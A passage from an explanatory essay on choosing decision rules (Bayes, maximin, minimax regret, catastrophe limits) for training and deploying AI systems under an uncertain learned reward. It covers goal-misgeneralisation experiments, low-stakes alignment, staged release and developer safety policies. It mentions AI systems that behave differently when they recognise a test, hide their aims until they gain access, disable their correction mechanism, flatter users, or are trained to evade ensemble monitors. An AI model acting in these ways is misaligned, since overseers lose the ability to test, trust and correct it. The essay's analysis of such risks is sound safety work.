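Wang and colleagues offer a second comparison that doesn't require a correct ranking. They limit how far the policy can move from its starting point and bound the regret of each rule. The bound for the value rule is large if the best permitted policy often gives answers that the data hardly cover. The bound for the regret rule counts only the differences between that policy and its plausible rivals, so poorly covered answers cancel out if all these policies give them equally often. This is an advantage when the policies are similar, but the regret rule's bound can be the larger of the two when they differ a lot, so this comparison doesn't settle which rule is better either.

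### Rare situations that tell two goals apart

Regret has also helped with goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the policy learns to pursue something else. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze gets a reward for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner of almost every training maze. The mouse may learn to run to the corner, and if the cheese is elsewhere after deployment, it will run capably to the wrong place. For this problem, the worst case ranges over situations rather than candidates for the true reward.

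*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training can produce a system that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, the best possible score in any maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and real training seldom gets closer than that to the optimum. However, its largest regret over all mazes, meaning its largest shortfall from the best possible score, can be close to 1. Making mazes with the cheese away from the corner rarer in training doesn't reduce that regret.

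Minimax regret closes this gap in theory. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has zero regret. If a policy's largest regret is within 0.01 of that minimum, the policy is within 0.01 of the optimum in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it might meet later.

In practice, a second algorithm looks for mazes in which the mouse has high regret and trains the mouse on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with training on a fixed mixture of levels. In two of three tasks, the fixed mixture produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals, and in the third task until about 1% did. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%. The strongest method, which could edit levels and used the best achievable score in each, still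 learned the right goal in every task at the lowest share tested, one level in 100,000.

That method relied on information that nobody would have in a realistic task. The practical versions estimate regret by subtracting the mouse's recent average score in a level from the best score it ever achieved there. In a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the telling levels had many keys and few chests, and the mouse rarely did well in them by luck. Its best score was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too small, so the search passed over those levels. As a result, one regret-based method did worse than the fixed mixture. Where the telling levels never occurred, the search could find them only if its edits could create them.

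An adversary that looks for low value instead of high regret would tend to choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese. The mouse learns nothing from those mazes because it scores zero whatever it does. Their regret is also zero, so the regret-based methods soon dropped them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to maximize worst-case value can produce the wrong goal for this kind of reason.

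All of these results assume that the reward is reliable in rare levels. A reward learned from comparisons may be least reliable there, because raters saw few of those levels. If the learned reward also treats reaching the corner as reaching the cheese, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret under that reward, so a search for high-regret levels won't find the error. Regret-based training can help in situations that training would otherwise neglect only if the reward is already correct there.

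### Training by a criterion and accepting by it

A developer who trains with a cautious objective must still decide whether to deploy the result, so the cautious system becomes another row in the table. Suppose a limited release is not available, and that cautious training gives up some of the gain when the learned reward is accurate but reduces the harm when it is badly off. With the earlier probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the invented values might be as follows.

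| Option | Accurate | Slightly off | Badly off | Average | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the ordinary system | 10 | 2 | −20 | 8.76 | −20 | 20 |
| Deploy the cautious system | 8 | 2 | −6 | 7.24 | −6 | 6 |
| Keep the current system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The Bayes criterion picks the ordinary system, minimax regret picks the cautious one, and maximin picks neither. Knowing that a company used "worst-case training" helps a reviewer understand how one row of the table was produced, but not decide which row to choose.

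A developer who accepts systems by their average may still have good reason to train with a cautious objective, because over-optimisation lowers the average too. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, for example, the best regret method's gain of 1.43 is an average over prompts under one stand-in for the true reward, which corresponds to a single column of the table. To find out whether the method also limits the worst regret, one would have to score the same policies under several rewards that fit the comparisons and see how badly each policy does under the least favourable one.

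Cautious training can also weaken the evidence used in the acceptance decision. When Coste and colleagues trained on the mean of an ensemble with noisy labels, the variance between the members grew about two and a half times, which would have warned anyone monitoring it. When they penalised the variance, it grew by only about 20%. Some of that difference reflects a better policy, since the true scores were higher. But the policy had also learned to avoid answers on which these members disagree, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the system is safe to deploy. The developer needs judges, preferably human, that were not used in training or tuning.

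## When the stakes call for a worst-case standard

Security engineers routinely assume the worst, and many AI safety researchers have adopted the habit. These researchers have several reasons for it, only some of which bear on whether to accept a learned reward.

### Adversaries, reliability and convenience

The clearest reason to use a worst-case standard is that someone may be trying to make the system fail. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of the prompts that could draw dangerous instructions from it. Attackers will search for the other 1% and share what they find, so the developer should judge the system by the most damaging prompt an attacker could discover. This acceptance standard takes the worst case over prompts, not over true rewards, so the developer can assume skilled attackers when filling in the "badly off" column and still weight the columns by their probabilities.

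People sometimes apply worst-case reasoning when no adversary is choosing against them. Suppose half of the policies a training run might produce are safe. If training favours neither kind, the developer has an even chance of getting a safe policy, whereas an adversary who could pick the policy would always pick an unsafe one. A large share of unsafe policies is a good reason to expect trouble, but without an adversary, that risk is an ordinary probability that should be weighed in an average-case assessment.

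Sometimes a good outcome depends on many unrelated things all going right. Suppose there are a hundred ways for a project to go badly wrong, such as an infiltrator on the rating team who corrupts the comparisons, and each has an independent 1% chance. The chance that none happens is only 37%. To raise it to 95%, the developer has to reduce each risk to about 0.05%. This justifies work on dangers that sound far-fetched individually. But the calculation uses probabilities, so it supports a very demanding average-case standard rather than maximin.

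Worst cases can also be easier to think about. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, which is rarely true, because a method that works under that assumption also works in every milder case. If they find no such method, they learn that someone has to keep eavesdroppers out by other means. The corresponding fact about acceptance is that, for any probabilities $\pi$,

$$\min_s w(c,s) \;\le\; \sum_s \pi(s)\,w(c,s).$$

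An option that is good enough in its worst state is also good enough on average, but one that fails in its worst state may still be well worth having. The convenience of a worst-case standard is therefore a reason to use it in research, but not to use it to decide which systems to accept. A researcher who attempts the hardest version of a problem and fails loses some time, while a reviewer who rejects every system that falls short of that version also gives up the benefits those systems would have brought people.

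An argument about where research effort matters most also doesn't affect how cautious a reviewer should be. Suppose the chance $P$ of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research accumulates. A little extra research then raises $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$, which is about 25 times larger at 50% than at 1% or 99%. Optimists should therefore prepare for worse worlds than they expect, and pessimists for better ones.

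### Is training an adversary?

Training on a learned reward resembles an attack on it, because the algorithm searches for high scores and some of the highest scores are errors. This is why over-optimisation happens. Some people conclude that a learned reward should have to withstand the worst that optimisation could do to it.

Suppose the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward scores every answer correctly except one in 1,000, which it overrates by 10.

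| How the system picks its answer | Average overrating |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.01 |
| Highest score of 16 | 0.16 |
| Highest score of 10,000 | 10 |

A test on random answers would understate the last system's error a thousandfold, but a developer who samples that system's own answers will find an overrated one almost every time. An average is still the right measure, provided it is taken over the optimised system's answers.

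The search also does less damage than an enemy would. Suppose it picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers, whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward overrates ten of them, chosen at random, by 10 points and scores the rest correctly. The search picks the best of the ten, which has a true value of about 1.5 on average. An enemy would pick the worst, at about −1.5. Optimisation against a learned reward doesn't target bad outcomes, though it can still be disastrous because it ignores whatever the reward leaves out.

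When a finished policy serves ordinary users, the learned reward's average error may shift, but no adversary is choosing the answers, so a worst-case standard is unnecessary. An average-case standard is enough only if the judges can recognise the errors, since judges with the same blind spot as the learned reward will approve the answers it overrates, wherever they come from. The distribution of answers must also stay the same. Attackers change their prompts when the developer blocks the old ones, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. In these cases, past answers are a poor sample of future ones, and it is reasonable to assume an adversary.

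### When mistakes can be corrected

Sampling a system's real answers takes time, and the system may do harm in the meantime. Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In that case, all that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When users start asking new kinds of question, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

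Christiano makes this precise. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value if the system gives output $y$ at decision $t$ and does what people want from then on. Let $y_t$ be its actual output, and $y_t^*$ the output of a system that does what people want. Once the system has given $y_t$, good behaviour from the next decision onwards is worth $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. When one adds up the losses from single decisions, neighbouring terms therefore cancel:

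$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big] = U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T).$$

The right-hand side is the total loss from using the actual system, so we can assess small losses on individual decisions by adding them up. Christiano's target is a total loss of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can lose and $k$ is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. Standard training provably meets this target for a simple (convex) class of problems. Christiano has no proof for neural networks but expects them to behave similarly.

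Up to constant factors, the target is a fraction $k/\sqrt{T}$ of the largest possible loss, $\rho T$. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, that fraction is 10% after 100 million decisions and 1% after 10 billion. But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, $\rho$ equals that entire value, and the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it.

The argument also assumes that the developer can calculate $U_t$ exactly, and so has a perfect reward. Christiano assumes this to separate the search for a good objective from the prevention of rare disasters. Low stakes therefore justify averaging over decisions, but they don't remove doubt about the true reward. If raters can't see a fault, each round of retraining will reproduce it. Christiano points out that even in a world where any big change takes thousands of tiny steps, AI could do enormous damage if people didn't understand the steps.

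Whether the stakes are low can also depend on who is affected. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version in about a day, but a user who had already acted on the flattery may not have been able to undo the consequences.

In high-stakes settings, a single failure is irreversible, for example because the system disables the mechanism meant to correct it. Suppose a system will make a billion decisions, any of which could be such a failure. For a 99% chance of avoiding them all, the probability of failure per decision must be below about 1 in 100 billion. To establish that with 95% confidence from test results alone, a developer would need about 300 billion tests without a failure. A good test average therefore can't justify acceptance here. The developer needs another kind of evidence, such as proof that the system can't access anything it could irreversibly damage.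 Such evidence can make the probability of disaster very low but seldom zero, so a maximin reviewer would still reject the reward.

### How much evidence acceptance needs

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Manski takes this definition from Heather Douglas, who discussed studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Too many false positives in these studies lead to overregulation, and too many false negatives lead to underregulation, so anyone who sets the standard of evidence is also choosing between those harms.

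Suppose a learned reward has a 2% chance of being badly off and is otherwise accurate. Deploying an accurate reward gains 10. An accurate reward passes every available test, and a badly off one passes each test one time in ten. A Bayesian developer deploys if the odds that the reward is badly off are lower than the ratio of the gain from deploying an accurate reward to the harm from deploying a badly off one.

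| Harm if badly off | Highest acceptable probability | Tests the system must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 4 |

The Bayes criterion thus becomes much stricter as the harm grows, so high stakes alone are not an argument against averaging. But the four tests in the last row are enough only if passing one test doesn't make a badly wrong reward more likely to pass the next. Tests written by the same people for the same raters probably don't meet that condition. If nobody can defend a probability as low as 0.001%, the developer needs a rule that doesn't require one.

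How much each harm or gain counts in the calculation is a value judgement, so two reviewers who agree on all the evidence can still reasonably disagree about whether to accept the learned reward.

Manski criticizes philosophers, including Richard Rudner in 1953, for assuming that a scientist must accept or reject each hypothesis. A decision-maker can instead leave several hypotheses open and choose an option that does tolerably well under all of them. Manski would measure inductive risk by regret. On this approach, a developer can release a system to some users without accepting that its reward is accurate. Someone must still make a value judgement about how bad each error would be.

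### Who loses from delay and from failure

The developer's table gives each outcome a single value, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose the gain of 10 from deploying an accurate reward and the loss of 20 from deploying a badly inaccurate one are split as follows.

| | Accurate | Badly off | Gains on average if "badly off" is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 | −1 | 80% |
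| Users | 6 | −4 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 0 | −15 | never |
| Total | 10 | −20 | 33% |

A developer who counts only its own profits would deploy a system even at probabilities of harm where society as a whole should expect a net loss. People who don't use the system have reason to object to any probability above zero, unless someone compensates them. They never agreed to the risk and get none of the benefit, which seems a better argument for a worst-case standard than the size of the harm. Taken literally, though, this argument would let any bystander veto any product that poses the slightest risk to outsiders. A limit on the risk protects bystanders with less loss to everyone else.

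Delay also harms people, but they are harder to identify because few of them know which system would have helped them. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, one researcher argues that a definitive solution to AI safety could take many years and that developers can't count on being able to wait, because regulation is sparse, the industry is competitive and powerful AI has immense potential benefits. Only the delay of those benefits is directly a loss to society. If a rival launches a similar system first, the slower company loses customers, but those customers still get a system.

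Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a stronger version of the argument from competition. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. That could well be true of a single company, but every company can reason this way, and the total risk may then be high even though each adds only a little to what the others would have caused anyway. Anthropic itself calls this a collective action problem.

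### A limit on catastrophe

One compromise is to limit the probability of catastrophe and use averages for everything else. If $\varepsilon$ is the limit, the rule is

$$\max_{c}\; \sum_s \pi(s)\,w(c,s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{catastrophe}\mid c) \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a catastrophe would occur only if the developer fully deployed a badly off reward, and the rule limits the probability of catastrophe to 1%. If the reward has a 2% probability of being badly off, the developer can't fully deploy and chooses the limited release. If the system then passes a test that a badly off reward passes one time in ten, the probability falls to 0.2% and the developer can fully deploy. Maximin would still keep the current system. Under the plain Bayes criterion, a large enough gain could justify a risk of catastrophe above the limit, but this rule doesn't allow that.

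The limit has to cover more than one launch, because a hundred launches that each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Someone therefore has to set a total risk limit for a company, or for the whole industry, and divide it up. The rule also can't be used to choose between options if all of them, including the fallback, exceed the limit. A hospital that is losing patients because it lacks a better diagnostic system might be in that position, and the sensible course is then probably to choose the lowest-risk option.

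The rule needs a probability of catastrophe, so it also brings back the problem of a doubtful prior. A developer who distrusts any single estimate can require the probability to be below $\varepsilon$ under every plausible prior. Worst-case reasoning then applies only to catastrophe, and a doubtful prior about minor faults doesn't delay a launch.

### Releasing in stages

A fractional release hedges between two errors, and it can also produce evidence for the next decision. Let the current system be worth between $L_C$ and $U_C$ and the new one between $L_N$ and $U_N$. If neither is certain to be better, the share of users who should get the new system under minimax regret is, according to Manski,

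$$\frac{U_N - L_C}{(U_N - L_C) + (U_C - L_N)}.$$

This is the earlier formula $G/(G+H)$, where $G$ is now the most users could gain by switching and $H$ is the most they could lose. A planner who treats successive groups of people can recalculate the share for each group from the results so far. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. In the following example, the current system's value is uncertain, and only the new system's range narrows.

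| Stage | New system | Current system | Share given the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −20 to 10 | −6 to 4 | 40% |
| Second | −2 to 8 | −6 to 4 | 70% |
| Third | 5 to 9 | −6 to 4 | 100% |

This calculation treats each stage separately, which is why the first share is so large. If a small group would reveal nearly as much as a large one, a smaller start is better. For example, assume the developer's original values for Deploy and Keep, with gains and harms building up evenly over ten months. The developer gives the system to 5% of users in the first month, and to everyone afterwards unless a serious fault appears. If the reward is accurate, the slow start loses 0.95. If the reward is badly off and the first month always shows this, the loss is 0.1. The largest regret is therefore 0.95, compared with 6.7 for the best fixed share. If the first month misses a badly off reward one time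 in ten, the largest regret rises to 1.9, still well below 6.7.

Suppose the fault does no harm until nearly everyone has the system. The developer then learns nothing from the first month, goes on to full deployment, and loses 18 over the other nine months if nobody can stop it. This is only slightly less than the 20 lost by deploying at once, and a clean first month may have made everyone more confident.

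Some faults are too rare to show up reliably in a small first stage of release. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a first stage of a million, but would occur about a hundred times in a billion. Other faults appear only when many people use the system. Financial advice that is harmless when a few people follow it could cause a crash when millions sell the same shares on the same day. Harms that take years to appear won't show up during a pilot, and a system that hides its aims could behave well until it has wider access. Staged release also works only if the developer can stop it, and a developer who has published a model's parameters for download can't get them back.

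Slow expansion therefore protects well against faults that are visible, reasonably common and proportional to use. For other faults, a developer has to find the danger before release or limit what the system can do.

### What developers and the EU have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready among the features these policies share. The policies therefore contain acceptance criteria of a sort, though they concern the most severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, rather than errors in learned rewards generally.

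OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the level of assurance required is very unclear. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

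OpenAI has since applied staging to training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. This approach has the same weakness as a staged release if some behaviour emerges only in the largest run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold, which it did in cybersecurity.

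According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic instead publishes reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is closer to an average-case criterion. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' systems pose anyway, the company's board and an oversight trust must approve it. A stricter rule applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development until it has one. The standard depends on what happens if the company holds back, because when it has close rivals, somebody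 else deploys instead.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to a fixed limit. For each serious risk, signatories normally define measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. They add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests underestimating the model or people getting around safeguards, and they go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The acceptance rule doesn't mention benefits, so a very useful model gets no extra allowance for risk. But each company chooses and justifies its own tiers, so two companies could both follow the code and reach opposite decisions about the same model.
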